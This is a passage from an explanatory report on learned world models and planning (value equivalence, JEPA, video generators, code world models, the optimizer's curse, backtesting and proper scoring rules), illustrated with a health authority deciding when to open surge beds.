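Two models are value equivalent, for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$, if they give the same result for every $\pi$ in $\Pi$ and every $v$ in $\mathcal{V}$. Suppose the authority has 100 normal beds. Model A gives an 80 per cent chance of 90 patients next week and a 20 per cent chance of 110. Model B gives an 80 per cent chance of 60 patients and a 20 per cent chance of 110. Their forecasts for an ordinary week differ by 30 patients, but both models give the same expected cost for opening the surge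 beds and the same expected cost for keeping them closed, because the cost depends only on whether patients outnumber beds.

Now suppose the board adds 10,000 per patient for agency nurses. Model A expects 94 patients and model B expects 70, so their cost estimates differ by 240,000 and they are no longer equivalent. Grimm and colleagues prove that, in general, fewer models remain equivalent to the true one as policies and functions are added, until only a perfect model is left. They also show that when a class of models is too simple to include the true model, ordinary maximum-likelihood training can miss a member of the class that is exactly value equivalent. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) extended the theory, and a simplified form of MuZero's loss limits the error under the extended definition.

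In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 80 MuZero agents on three games and checked the values the agents' models predicted. In practice, the models were generally too inaccurate to evaluate policies, and they became less accurate the more a policy differed from the one used to collect the data. MuZero partly avoids this problem by searching mostly among moves to which its policy already gives high probability.

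For a health authority, these are serious drawbacks. A MuZero model would be least reliable for opening rules that nobody has tried, an auditor could learn very little from its hidden state, and a change in costs would require retraining. The original version also predicts a single next state for each action rather than a range of possible ones. According to Hafner and colleagues, its descendant EfficientZero had the best results on the two-hour Atari benchmark in 2023. EfficientZero needed less data than MuZero but still learned by playing the game.

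### Joint-embedding models

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) also predicts a summary and ignores detail, but it doesn't need rewards to learn what to ignore. Yann LeCun proposed the idea in 2022. The best-documented version for planning is Meta's V-JEPA 2 (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025).

Its training has two stages. In the first, the developers hide parts of a video, and the model predicts a summary of the hidden parts from the visible ones. It minimises

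$$\big\lVert P_\phi(\Delta, E_\theta(x)) - \mathrm{sg}(E_{\bar\theta}(y))\big\rVert_1$$

where $x$ is the video with gaps, $y$ is the complete video, $E$ is the encoder, $P$ is the predictor, and $\Delta$ marks where the gaps are. The double bars add up the absolute differences. The encoder could reduce this loss to zero by producing the same summary for every video, a failure known as collapse. To prevent it, training holds the target fixed and computes it with $\bar\theta$, a slowly moving average of the encoder's parameters. The developers used more than a million hours of video from public sources, and none of it recorded actions.

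In the second stage, they froze the encoder and trained a new predictor of about 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. The arm's logs recorded the position, angle and opening of its gripper in each frame, and the change in these values between frames served as the action. The loss compares the predicted and actual frame summaries after one step and again after a two-step rollout. The data included failed attempts and had no labels for task or success.

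The resulting model, V-JEPA 2-AC, controlled robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of its training data. In 20 trials per task, it picked up a cup and put it in the right place 80 per cent of the time, and did the same with a box 65 per cent of the time. Octo, a model that imitates recorded robot movements, succeeded 15 per cent of the time with the cup and 10 per cent with the box. The trials used a few simple objects, and the longer tasks relied on pictures of intermediate goals. Assran and colleagues also tried several camera positions by hand until one worked, because the model has to infer from the image which way the arm will move.

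The standard design has two weaknesses that would matter to an institution. First, *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) proves that a model trained to predict the summary of a single next frame cannot learn velocity from that target, whatever encoder it uses, because a still image doesn't record speed. Likewise, a count of ninety patients tonight doesn't show whether the number is rising or falling. The proposed remedy, TI-JEPA, represents position and motion separately, and it also improved planning. Second, the standard design predicts one future with no probabilities. *VJEPA* (2026), in which the V stands for "variational", not "video", predicts a distribution instead. But *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a review of the field, notes that this version has so far been tested only in theory and on toy problems. Another newer version, *H-JEPA* (2026), learns a hierarchy of models for visual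 planning.

There is also commercial interest in using such systems in hospitals. Tran reports that AMI Labs, which LeCun co-founded, has partnered with the clinical AI company Nabla. Nabla expects these systems to leave a clear audit trail because they reason over an explicit internal state. But Tran also points out that a JEPA outputs an abstract vector, which people can interpret only after attaching it to a further task, so Nabla's claim needs evidence.

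### Video generators

A generative video model predicts the images themselves. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes its task as predicting the next stretch of video from the current observation, a series of actions and an instruction in words. Many of these models use diffusion. In training, developers add random noise to a recorded clip, and the network learns to remove it. To generate a clip, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in stages. Different starting noise gives a different clip, so repeated runs show a range of futures. The frequency of an outcome across those runs needs checking before anyone treats it as a probability.

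Nvidia's Cosmos learned from 20 million hours of video. After further training on records that include a robot's commands, it can respond to those commands. According to Tran, Genie 3 learned from video without recorded actions, inferring what had happened between frames and building its own vocabulary of actions.

Video preserves spatial detail that a latent summary may lose, and people can look at the output. But convincing images are not enough for control, as Hou and colleagues warn, and generating them is slow. When Assran and colleagues used Cosmos to control the robot arm, choosing one action took four minutes. V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds, even though it examined ten times as many candidates in each round of its search. Cosmos moved the arm to a target in 80 per cent of trials but never completed a pick-and-place task. Meta was comparing its own model with a competitor's, and it says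 this was the first reported attempt to control a robot with Cosmos, so later versions may do better. Nvidia has since developed Cosmos Policy, which outputs motor commands instead of video.

A hospital authority could use a video generator to train ambulance robots or try out the layout of a new ward, but the Monday decision doesn't require predicting images.

### Forecasters for one domain

Some of the most widely used learned models take no actions at all. In weather forecasting, three designs set the pattern:

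| Model | Design | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| GraphCast (Google DeepMind, 2023) | Graph network | Places the atmosphere on a mesh of points and passes information between neighbours |
| AIFS (European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts) | Transformer | Learns which parts of the atmosphere to weigh when updating each other part |
| GenCast (Google DeepMind, 2024) | Diffusion | Starts from noise and refines it into one possible future state |

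All three were trained on decades of reconstructed global weather, and they forecast by rollout. In 2025, the European Centre made AIFS operational and added a version that produces a set of forecasts.

The training loss determines whether such a model can give the authority a probability. GraphCast is trained to minimise squared error, so its best forecast is the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose next week will bring either 80 or 120 patients, with equal probability, and the hospitals have 105 normal beds. The best forecast by squared error is 100, which will not occur and would lead the authority to expect no overload. A diffusion model trained on the same records would produce about 80 in half its runs and about 120 in the other half, so the authority could read off a 50 per cent chance of overload.

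Graph forecasters also exist for epidemics, but Su and colleagues object that they have no way to represent measures such as restrictions. When such a model predicts a fall in cases, its forecast doesn't show whether restrictions are working or hospitals are testing less. This objection is strong if a government wants to choose the restrictions, but much weaker for the surge beds, because opening them doesn't change how many people fall ill.

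### Models written as program code

When someone can state the rules, a model doesn't have to learn them from data. Programmers have always written simulators from stated rules, and a language model can now do much of the writing. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a user lists the variables and actions and explains the rules in plain language. A language model then writes a program that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. The system accepts the program only if it runs safely and never breaks conditions the user has declared, such as that a queue cannot have a negative length. A second language model can also check the program against the rules. The program has no training loss, and anyone who reads code can inspect it.

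The main advantage of a program is in long rollouts. If a model makes a mistake in a fraction $\epsilon$ of its steps, a rollout of $t$ steps is entirely correct with probability of about $(1-\epsilon)^t$. With a 5 per cent error rate, only 36 per cent of 20-step rollouts would be free of mistakes, while a program with the right rules would make none. Schwoebel and colleagues tested this on three small worlds, one of them a hospital triage queue. Their programs got all 24 of the 20-step rollouts exactly right, while a language model that predicted each next state directly got none right. The programs also correctly answered every question about states far outside the usual range, while a small neural network trained on 10,000 examples got all of them wrong.

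The comparison favours code, since the network had to infer from examples the rules that the programs' author received in writing. Passing the checks also doesn't show that a program is right. With a weak language model, the system accepted every program, though none fully matched the rules. Even a program that follows its written rules perfectly will be wrong if those rules are mistaken. The authority can write down how many beds it has, how much notice nurses need and what an overload costs, but it has to estimate next week's admissions from data.

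### The shortage of recorded actions

A learned model that responds to actions needs examples that pair an action with its outcome, and these are far rarer than plain observations. V-JEPA 2 trained on one hour of robot records for every 16,000 hours of ordinary video.

Recent work suggests that a model can learn most of what it knows without recorded actions. Dreamer 4 learned how its controls work from a small amount of video with recorded actions and learned the rest from video without them. According to Tran, Genie 3 went further and inferred the actions. An institution might take a similar approach by training a model on admissions from many hospitals, then using its own few records to fit the effects of its decisions.

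This will probably work less well in a hospital. In a game or a robot log, the same small action occurs thousands of times in many situations, and its effect is usually visible within a second. An authority that opened its surge beds in 40 of the past 520 weeks has only 40 examples, nearly all from bad winters. A school closure may take weeks to affect hospital admissions, and other things change in the meantime. A model also can't infer from an admissions curve that a closure took place, since milder weather or less testing can produce the same bend.

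Su and colleagues fill the gap with a simulator, which can show what would have happened under any measure. EpiMind's response to actions therefore depends on the simulator's assumptions about how restrictions work. Su and colleagues caution that real records have the same flaw as records of early evacuations, because regions tend to tighten restrictions when outbreaks get worse.

### Matching a design to the decision

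The horizons below are those that developers have trained or tested, and an institution should not assume that a design works beyond them.

| Design | Data it needs | Horizon | Explicit uncertainty | Response to actions | Ease of inspection | Decisions it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent dynamics (DreamerV3, EpiMind) | Many records with actions and rewards, or a simulator | 16 steps in DreamerV3's training rollouts | Yes | Yes | Moderate, since a decoder turns states back into figures | Repeated choices that change the system |
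| Value-equivalent (MuZero) | Very large numbers of trials with rewards | 5 steps in training | None in the original | Yes, best near familiar policies | Poor | One fixed goal that a program can practise safely |
| Joint-embedding (V-JEPA 2) | Huge amounts of plain video and some records of actions | One step at a time in the robot trials | None in the standard form | Yes, after the second stage | Poor | Control of robots and other machines with many sensors |
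| Video generator (Cosmos, Genie 3) | Huge amounts of video | A few minutes for Genie 3 | Through repeated runs | Yes, if its training covered actions | Easy to watch, hard to verify | Training and testing machines that rely on cameras |
| Domain forecaster (GraphCast, AIFS, GenCast) | Long records without actions | 10 to 15 days for weather | In versions that produce many forecasts | None | Hard to read, easy to compare with outcomes | Precautions that do not change the event |
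| Program code | Written rules | As long as the rules hold | Only if someone writes it in | Yes, as written | Good | Capacity, stock, schedules and budgets |

For the contract as it stands, the authority should combine two of these designs. A forecaster without actions predicts the range of patient numbers for the week, and a short program compares each number with the normal beds and applies the costs. If the forecaster produces 1,000 possible weeks and patients outnumber the beds in 230 of them, the estimated probability is 0.23. This is above the 0.2 threshold, so the authority opens the surge beds. If the cost of opening them changes, someone can edit one line of the program without changing the forecaster. With about 520 weeks of records, the forecaster should start as something close to ridge regression with a spread around its predictions.

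Postponing planned operations, by contrast, would change demand. The authority could still avoid using a model that learns how demand responds to actions if it knows how many planned operations lead to intensive care and how long those patients stay, because the program can subtract them. A latent dynamics model is worth considering when the decision affects the epidemic itself, as it would if several regions had to choose restrictions and share vaccine. Even then, Su and colleagues' results suggest comparing it with an 84-parameter regression before paying for it.

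## Comparing plans inside the model

A health authority planning for a whole winter has to choose a series of actions, such as opening surge beds in some weeks and postponing planned operations in others. Each choice affects later weeks because postponed patients eventually come back. A world model can compare such plans by simulating each one over the winter. Searching more plans can turn up better ones, but it also makes it more likely that the top plan's score is partly due to the model's errors.

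### From a short list to a full search

The simplest method is to score a short list of plans. Staff write down three, and the program runs each through 1,000 simulated winters and averages the costs. If the cost of a winter has a standard deviation of about 10 million, the average has a standard error of $10/\sqrt{1000}$, or about 0.3 million. The program should use the same simulated epidemics for every plan, so that none looks worse because its runs included harsher winters. This is easy when the model is program code. Schwoebel and colleagues store the random-number seed in the model's state, which let them replay a simulated queue exactly. More runs reduce sampling noise, but they don't correct errors in the model.

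A list of three plans leaves out most of what the authority could do. Opening or closing the beds in each of six weeks gives $2^6 = 64$ plans, and doing so in each of 52 weeks gives about 4.5 quadrillion. Model-predictive control keeps the number manageable by planning a short way ahead, taking one step and planning again. On Monday, the program scores all 64 six-week plans, and the authority carries out only the first week of the cheapest. The next Monday, the program scores another 64, starting from the actual patient count instead of last week's prediction, so old errors don't carry forward. If there are too many plans to list, the program can draw some at random, keep the best few, draw new ones close to those and repeat.

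However, a simple version of this method scores each plan as a fixed sequence, as if nobody could change the plan later. Suppose the chance of an overload is 10 per cent in the first week. There is then a 30 per cent chance that admissions rise. If they do, the chance of an overload in the second week is 60 per cent; otherwise it is 5 per cent. As before, opening the beds costs 2 million a week and an overload costs 10 million, but an agency offers to staff the beds for both weeks for 2.5 million if the authority signs today.

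| Plan | Average cost in millions |
|---|---|
| Closed in both weeks | 3.15 |
| Closed, then open | 3.00 |
| Sign the agency's offer | 2.50 |
| Closed, then open only if admissions rise | 1.95 |

A program that compares only fixed sequences of choices would select signing the offer. Tree search finds the cheaper fourth plan because its tree has a branch for every choice and every possible event. It works backwards from the end, averaging costs over events and keeping the cheapest option at each choice. But with two choices and three levels of demand a week, the tree has 46,656 endings after six weeks, so programs such as MuZero explore only the more promising branches.

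The program can also search in advance by training a policy on rollouts. It might start with the rule "open the beds when the chance of overload exceeds 0.3", apply it in thousands of simulated winters and keep any change that lowers the average cost. *Large Model Empowered Embodied AI* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes world models as a place for robots to run trials and accumulate experience. The finished policy gives an answer immediately, but it needs retraining if the costs change, and staff see its recommendation without the alternatives it beat.

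### How errors accumulate

All four methods depend on rollouts, and a short derivation shows how much damage accumulated errors can do to them.

The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. Suppose that, for every state and action, the model's distribution for the next state is within $e$ of the true one in total variation. With $e = 0.01$, the model might give an event a 24 per cent chance when the true figure is 23 per cent. Suppose also that the model and reality start from the same known state and follow the same plan, and that each week earns a reward between 0 and 1.

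After one step, the two distributions differ by at most $e$. In the next step, the existing difference cannot grow by itself, because passing two distributions through the same dynamics never moves them further apart. The model's new error adds at most another $e$. After $t$ steps the difference is therefore at most $te$, and since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected reward at that step is also wrong by at most $te$. The first reward comes from the known starting state and has no error. Adding up all $H$ steps gives

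$$|\hat J - J| \le \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} te = e\,\frac{H(H-1)}{2}$$

where $J$ is the plan's true value and $\hat J$ is its value in the model. With $e = 0.01$, the error is at most 0.45 out of a possible 10 for a ten-week plan, and at most 13.3 out of 52 for a year. To be certain that two plans are in the right order, the authority would need their scores to differ by more than twice the limit, which is 0.9 for ten weeks and 26.5 for a year. A guarantee that requires one plan to beat another by half the maximum score is of little use.

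This is a worst case, though a model can come close to it. Suppose the true reward is 1 every week, but the model wrongly includes a 1 per cent weekly chance that all later rewards fall to zero. Over 52 weeks, the model would understate the plan's value by 11.3.

In many real systems, the effects of an early error fade. Intensive-care patients recover or die, so a mistake about this week's admissions has little effect on the number of patients three months later. If the true dynamics removed half of any existing difference each week, the difference could never exceed $2e$, and the limit for the year would fall from 13.3 to 1.0. The authority should therefore measure how its model's errors grow with the horizon before it rules out longer plans.

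The weakest assumption is that $e$ holds for every state and action, including actions that nobody has recorded.

### Why the best-looking plan is overrated

Even a model whose errors average zero for every plan will tend to overrate the plan it ranks first. If 100 plans would all save the same amount, the model will overestimate some and underestimate others, and it will rank first the plan whose savings it overestimates most. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006.

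Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof. Let $v_i$ be the true value of plan $i$ and $\tilde v_i$ its estimate. Plan $i^*$ has the highest estimate, and plan $i'$ is truly the best. Then

$$\tilde v_{i^*} - v_{i^*} \;\ge\; \tilde v_{i^*} - v_{i'} \;\ge\; \tilde v_{i'} - v_{i'}$$

The first inequality holds because no plan has a higher true value than $i'$, and the second because no plan has a higher estimate than $i^*$. The right-hand side is the error for one particular plan, so it averages zero. The left-hand side, the overestimate of the chosen plan, must therefore average zero or more.

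If the plans have equal true values and independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average overestimate is the expected maximum of $n$ draws:

$$\sigma\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

Here $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi$ is its cumulative probability. For 10 plans, the result is about 1.5 standard deviations. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* approximates it as 2.5 for 100 plans and 3.2 for 1,000. For the 64 six-week plans it is about 2.3, so if each estimate had a standard error of 1 million, the winning plan would look about 2.3 million better than it was.

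Equal plans are an extreme case. When one plan is clearly better than the others, the model usually picks it because it is better, and the overestimate shrinks. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, Smith and Winkler (2007) report that when three plans have true values one standard deviation apart, the chosen plan is overrated by 0.54 standard deviations on average. Their original paper gave 0.22 because of an error in the simulation, which made the overestimate appear to shrink faster than it does. The best plan is chosen 73 per cent of the time. When the plans are two standard deviations apart, the overestimate falls to 0.21 and the best plan is chosen 92 per cent of the time.

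Errors shared across plans also weaken the curse. If the epidemic forecast is too high, every plan looks too expensive, but none gains much advantage over the others. Most of the authority's plans would share a forecast, so the figures that assume independent errors are probably too high for them. A shared error can still make the whole budget wrong.

The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) points out in *The optimizer's curse* that the curse makes the estimate of what a decision will achieve too optimistic, but doesn't mean the decision was bad. He analyses a tree with many separate choices between two options. If an analyst picks the better-looking option at every choice and then averages the estimates, the estimated value of the whole tree is too high. Tree search repeats this process when its probabilities are estimates.

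When errors are random, a wider search is still worthwhile. Suppose the plans' true values and the model's errors both have a standard deviation of 1 million. The best-looking of 10 plans appears to be 2.2 million better than the average plan but is really 1.1 million better. The best-looking of 1,000 appears 4.6 million better but is really 2.3 million better. The wider search roughly doubles both the real gain and the overestimate.

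### When a search exploits the model

Some model errors are systematic, and a search for the best plan can select a plan because of them. This is known as model exploitation. Suppose hospitals have never postponed more than a tenth of their planned operations. A model fitted to their records might predict that postponing all of them would free ten times as many beds as postponing a tenth, without accounting for patients who would deteriorate and arrive later as emergencies. People drawing up a short list would probably leave out such an extreme plan, but a program that searches for the best predicted outcome will choose it because of the mistake.

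The risk grows quickly with the number of plans. If one plan in 100 benefits from a large fault of this kind, a random list of five contains such a plan about 5 per cent of the time. A random list of 1,000 almost certainly contains one, and the program will rank it near the top.

Yu and colleagues measure the result with the exploitability gap:

$$\text{XGap} = \hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)$$

The gap $\hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)$ is the value that the model predicts for a policy or plan $\hat\pi$, found by an optimiser with the model's help, minus the value it turns out to have. The policy's lift is its real improvement over a baseline. Both numbers are necessary. If a plan predicted to save 9 million compared with current practice saves 3 million, the gap is 6 million but the plan is still worth adopting. If it loses 2 million, the gap is 11 million and the authority should have kept its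 current practice.

A large gap also doesn't prove that the search exploited the model's errors, since the model might overrate every plan by the same 6 million. The authority should calculate the same gap for plans that staff wrote without the model. If the gap is much larger for optimised plans, the search is probably selecting for errors.

Developers almost never report this number. Yu and colleagues surveyed roughly forty works and found essentially none that did. The closest included Kinema4D, which compares success in the model with real success for fixed rollouts, and WHALE, which tests the quality of its uncertainty estimates. The count comes from the metrics in the survey's tables, so it may miss a result reported in an appendix. The absence is still striking, because model exploitation has long been a known problem in reinforcement learning. Tests that rank a fixed set of policies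 cannot replace this measurement, since an optimiser can find policies outside that set.

### A small planning experiment

Schwoebel and colleagues tested whether planning with a poor model can be worse than planning without one. They built a small simulation of a software project whose state includes bugs, a backlog of work and technical debt, which is the extra work that rushed code causes later. At every step, the debt creates new bugs. The score after 12 steps is the amount of work shipped minus the number of bugs and half the debt.

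The planner tried every sequence of actions up to a fixed depth inside its model, carried out the best first action in the actual simulation, then planned again. As in their rollout tests, Schwoebel and colleagues compared a program written from the rules with a language model that predicted each next state directly. They also ran the planner on the true rules and tested two methods that used no model.

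| Method | Steps ahead | Score | Planning time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning with the true rules | 3 | 7.5 | Less than 0.01 |
| Planning with the written program | 3 | 7.5 | 0.03 |
| Simple rule, no model | None | 5.0 | Less than 0.01 |
| Random actions, average of five runs | None | 3.8 | Not reported |
| Planning with the language model's predictions | 2 | 0.0 | 86 |

The language model's planner did worse than random actions because its false predictions led it away from productive work. But the test does not separate this cause from others. The planner looked two steps ahead rather than three because each prediction was so slow. When the language model's reply did not describe a valid state, the software assumed that nothing had changed, and Schwoebel and colleagues did not separate these failures from wrong predictions. They ran a model with 7 billion parameters on a laptop,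 so a stronger one might do much better. The written program's score is also less impressive than it looks, since a planner using an exact copy of the rules has to match one using the rules themselves.

In a related comparison, Schwoebel and colleagues gave several learned models 10,000 recorded steps each. A model that looked up the most similar past case answered every familiar test question correctly, and planning with it scored 5.7. A Koopman model, which transforms the state so that simple linear rules can predict it, answered 75 per cent correctly and scored 5.6. A small neural network answered 70 per cent correctly but scored −2.6. The last two models had similar accuracy but led to very different decisions, which is another case of objective mismatch. They attribute the negative scores to planners that moved into situations missing from the training data.

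Both experiments used small, synthetic worlds with rules that someone could write down in full. They show that a bad model can be worse than none, but a hospital can't use them to estimate how often that happens in practice.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct way to limit accumulated error is to shorten the rollouts. With $e = 0.01$, a 13-week plan has an error limit of 0.78. Four such plans, each starting from newly observed patient numbers, have a combined limit of 3.1, compared with 13.3 for a single 52-week plan. But 13-week rollouts leave out everything after week 13, so the planner might postpone operations until just past that date and count the freed beds as a pure gain. Developers can add an estimate of the value that remains at the end of the rollout, as MuZero does, but that estimate also has errors. The horizon should therefore be long enough to include the main delayed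 harms.

Ensembles help identify doubtful predictions. Developers train several models and run each plan through all of them, and wide disagreement is a warning that at least some of the models are wrong. Schwoebel and colleagues tried this with 30 programs and 900 test predictions, and the wrong predictions were exactly those that differed from the majority. However, they acknowledge that the method fails when the models share an error, and ten models trained on the same hospital records may all be wrong in the same way. Running ten models also takes about ten times as much computing as running one.

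Once a planner has an estimate of uncertainty, it can subtract a penalty for it:

$$\text{score} = \text{estimated value} - \lambda \times \text{uncertainty}$$

Pessimistic planning of this kind steers the search away from plans that look good only because the model knows little about them. Bayesian adjustment, which Smith and Winkler propose, pulls each estimate towards a typical value $m$:

$$\text{adjusted value} = m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(\text{estimate} - m)$$

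Here $\tau$ is the standard deviation of true values across plans, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the estimate's error. The adjustment moves a noisy estimate further towards $m$ than a precise one. If the assumed distributions are right, it removes the optimizer's curse. Ben-Haim asks where an analyst would get those distributions, and offers a method that doesn't need them. The analyst sets a minimum acceptable result and chooses the plan that can tolerate the largest error and still reach it.

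Suppose two plans promise to save 8 million and 7 million, but the estimate for the first is much less certain. A typical plan saves 5 million, $\tau$ is 2 million, $\lambda$ is 1 and the board requires savings of at least 4 million:

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated saving in millions | 8 | 7 |
| Standard deviation of the error in millions | 3 | 1 |
| Saving after the uncertainty penalty | 5 | 6 |
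| Saving after Bayesian adjustment | 5.9 | 6.6 |
| Error it can absorb, in standard deviations | 1.3 | 3.0 |

Plan B ranks first under all three methods, reversing the original ranking. But if the board required 7.5 million, plan A would rank first under Ben-Haim's method, because plan B is not expected to reach that figure.

A strong penalty for uncertainty also favours whatever the authority has always done, even if current practice is poor, because that is where it has the most data. Every method in the table also depends on a sensible estimate of uncertainty. If a model wrongly predicts the effects of postponing all operations but reports little uncertainty, that plan would receive almost no penalty. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend checking whether plans with low stated uncertainty really have small errors, and whether results improve when the planner rejects uncertain ones. They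 do not carry out these tests, and recognising unfamiliar conditions is a separate problem.

The strongest remedy is to test the chosen plan outside the model that selected it. If 100 plans are equally good, the winner's first score is too high by about 2.5 standard deviations on average, but a second, unbiased score with independent errors would not be inflated this way. A second model trained on the same records would not have independent errors. Yu and colleagues suggest searching for the plans with the highest predicted value, within safety limits, and running a safe selection of them in reality or in a trusted simulator. At a minimum, a robot's developers could check whether its top-scored plans succeed when the robot carries them out.

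Unlike a robot that can repeat a task many times, a health authority can observe only one winter a year. A single overload changes a winter's cost by 10 million, and if costs vary by about that much from year to year, the authority would need about 100 winters to measure the exploitability gap with a standard error of 1 million. It would have to rely instead on trials across many hospitals, or on a simulator that its staff built separately from the planning model. Until it has such evidence, it should use the model to compare a short list of plans that experienced staff consider workable, and keep the current plan unless another beats it by more than the likely error.

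## Scoring forecasts against what happened

The surge-bed forecaster only predicts patient numbers, so the authority can test it without trying out a new plan. It can run a backtest, which gives the model only the information available at the time of each forecast and compares its forecasts for past weeks with what happened.

### How to run a backtest

The authority fixes the model's inputs, training method and 0.2 threshold before anyone sees a test result. If developers try ten versions on the test weeks and report the best, its score will be inflated for the same reason that the best-looking of ten plans is overrated.

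Next, the authority splits its records by date. It could train the model on records up to the end of 2021 and forecast every week of 2022, then add 2022 to the training data and forecast 2023. Google DeepMind tested its hurricane model, WeatherNext Cyclones, this way. The developers settled the design using storms from 2022 and froze it, then tested the model on later years, retraining it before each one on data up to the end of the previous year (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026, *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*). Splitting the weeks at random would make the test much too easy. Many patients stay in intensive care for more than a week, so training on the weeks before and after a test week would give the model much of the answer.

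Information from after the forecast date can also enter a backtest less obviously, through corrected data. This is known as leakage. Suppose a hospital reports 92 patients on Monday and corrects the figure to 101 on Thursday. A backtest that uses the corrected table gives the model a figure staff did not have when they made the decision. The authority therefore needs copies of its data as they stood each Monday.

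Scoring should also account for delays in producing forecasts. The US National Hurricane Center issues a forecast three hours after each observation time, but the main US physics-based model takes about four hours to finish. In their *Forecast Verification Report* on the 2025 season, Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) therefore score the model's previous run, shifted to match the storm's latest observed position. Alet and colleagues make a similar adjustment for their own model, whose forecasts arrive about six and a half hours after the observations.

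The authority then needs a baseline, a simple forecast that the model has to beat. The hurricane center measures skill as the percentage by which a forecast reduces the baseline's error:

$$\text{skill} = 100 \times \frac{e_b - e_f}{e_b}$$

Here $e_b$ is the baseline's error and $e_f$ is the forecast's. For a storm's track, the baseline is CLIPER5, which uses the storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms but no data on today's atmosphere. For a storm's intensity (its maximum sustained wind speed), a similar baseline uses past storms and recent changes.

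A baseline shows whether a bad year was due to bad forecasting. The center's five-day intensity forecasts for the Atlantic were off by an average of 20.4 knots in 2025, compared with 13.6 over the previous five years. But the baseline's error nearly doubled, from 19.9 to 37.8 knots, because the storms were unusually hard to predict. Skill therefore rose from 32 to 46 per cent.

Critics have argued that such baselines are poor measures of difficulty and that the center should use an average of several models instead. Cangialosi and colleagues reply that between 1990 and 2009, CLIPER5's errors explained 67 per cent of the year-to-year variation in the center's one-day track errors, though only 23 per cent at five days. This supports using CLIPER5 to adjust for a difficult season. But CLIPER5 may still be easy to beat, so a buyer should also compare a new model with the best forecast already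 in use. For the surge beds, the comparison should include last week's patient count, the usual figure for the time of year, a ridge regression and the estimates of experienced staff.

After scoring the backtest, the authority should repeat the test on future weeks. Developers designing a model today know which past winters were bad, and splitting the data doesn't remove that knowledge. In a prospective test, the model produces a forecast every Monday, someone stores it with the date, and staff make the decision as they did before.

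### Scores that reward honest probabilities

A single probability is hard to call right or wrong, since an event with a 30 per cent chance should sometimes happen. Forecasters therefore average a score over many cases. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the overload happened and 0 if it did not:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

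A lower score is better. Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability of an overload is $q$ but states $p$. The score the forecaster should expect is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The second term does not depend on $p$, and the first is zero only when $p = q$, so the best strategy is to state the probability one believes. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

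Many reasonable-looking scores don't reward forecasters for stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has probability $q$ but states $p$, the expected value of the absolute difference $|p - y|$ is $q + p(1-2q)$. When $q$ is 0.3, the forecaster scores best by stating zero. A developer who trained or selected a surge-bed model on that score would favour models that report no risk in weeks when the authority ought to open the beds.

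The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, applies the same idea to a forecast of a number, such as next week's patients. If $F(x)$ is the forecast probability that at most $x$ patients will need a bed, and $y$ is the number who do, then

$$\text{CRPS} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{x \ge y\}\big)^2\,dx$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{x \ge y\}$ equals 1 when $x$ is at least $y$ and 0 otherwise. The formula adds up a Brier score for every possible number of beds, and an honest probability is best for each of them, so an honest distribution is best overall. When a model produces a set of possible futures, called an ensemble, an equivalent formula is easier to use:

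$$\text{CRPS} = \mathbb{E}|X - y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|X - X'|$$

Here $X$ and $X'$ are two independent draws from the forecast. The first term measures how far the forecast is from the outcome, and the second gives credit for spread.

Suppose a week will bring either 80 or 120 patients with equal probability. If a model gives each number a 50 per cent chance, draws from its forecast are on average 20 patients from the outcome and 20 from each other, so its CRPS is $20 - 10 = 10$ patients. A model that predicts exactly 100 scores 20. The squared error of the average forecast is the same for both models, since both average 100.

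Weather services now use this score to train models as well as to judge them. *AIFS ENS becomes operational* describes a learned ensemble that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) trained on the CRPS, and WeatherNext Cyclones uses a version that corrects for the limited number of ensemble members. Alet and colleagues point out that the score is calculated separately for each place and time, so it does not necessarily capture how conditions at different places and times vary together. Likewise, an authority with five hospitals could have a good forecast for each and still misjudge the chance that all five fill up in the same week, when none can lend beds to another.

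### Reading a calibration plot

An average score can hide a serious fault. Suppose the authority backtests its model on 260 weeks, and the model states only three different probabilities:

| Forecast | Weeks | Overloads | Observed frequency | Choice at the 0.2 threshold | Cost in millions | Cost of the opposite choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 160 | 3 | 2% | Keep closed | 30 | 320 |
| 10% | 50 | 15 | 30% | Keep closed | 150 | 100 |
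| 70% | 50 | 35 | 70% | Open | 100 | 350 |

In the 50 weeks with a 10 per cent forecast, the authority never opened the beds, and 15 overloads cost it 150 million. Opening the beds every week would have cost 100 million.

The model's Brier score over all 260 weeks is still 0.100. Overloads occurred in 20 per cent of the weeks, and forecasting that rate every week would have scored 0.162, so the model is 39 per cent better than this baseline. Changing the 10 per cent forecasts to 30 per cent would improve the score only slightly, to 0.092, but would save the authority 50 million.

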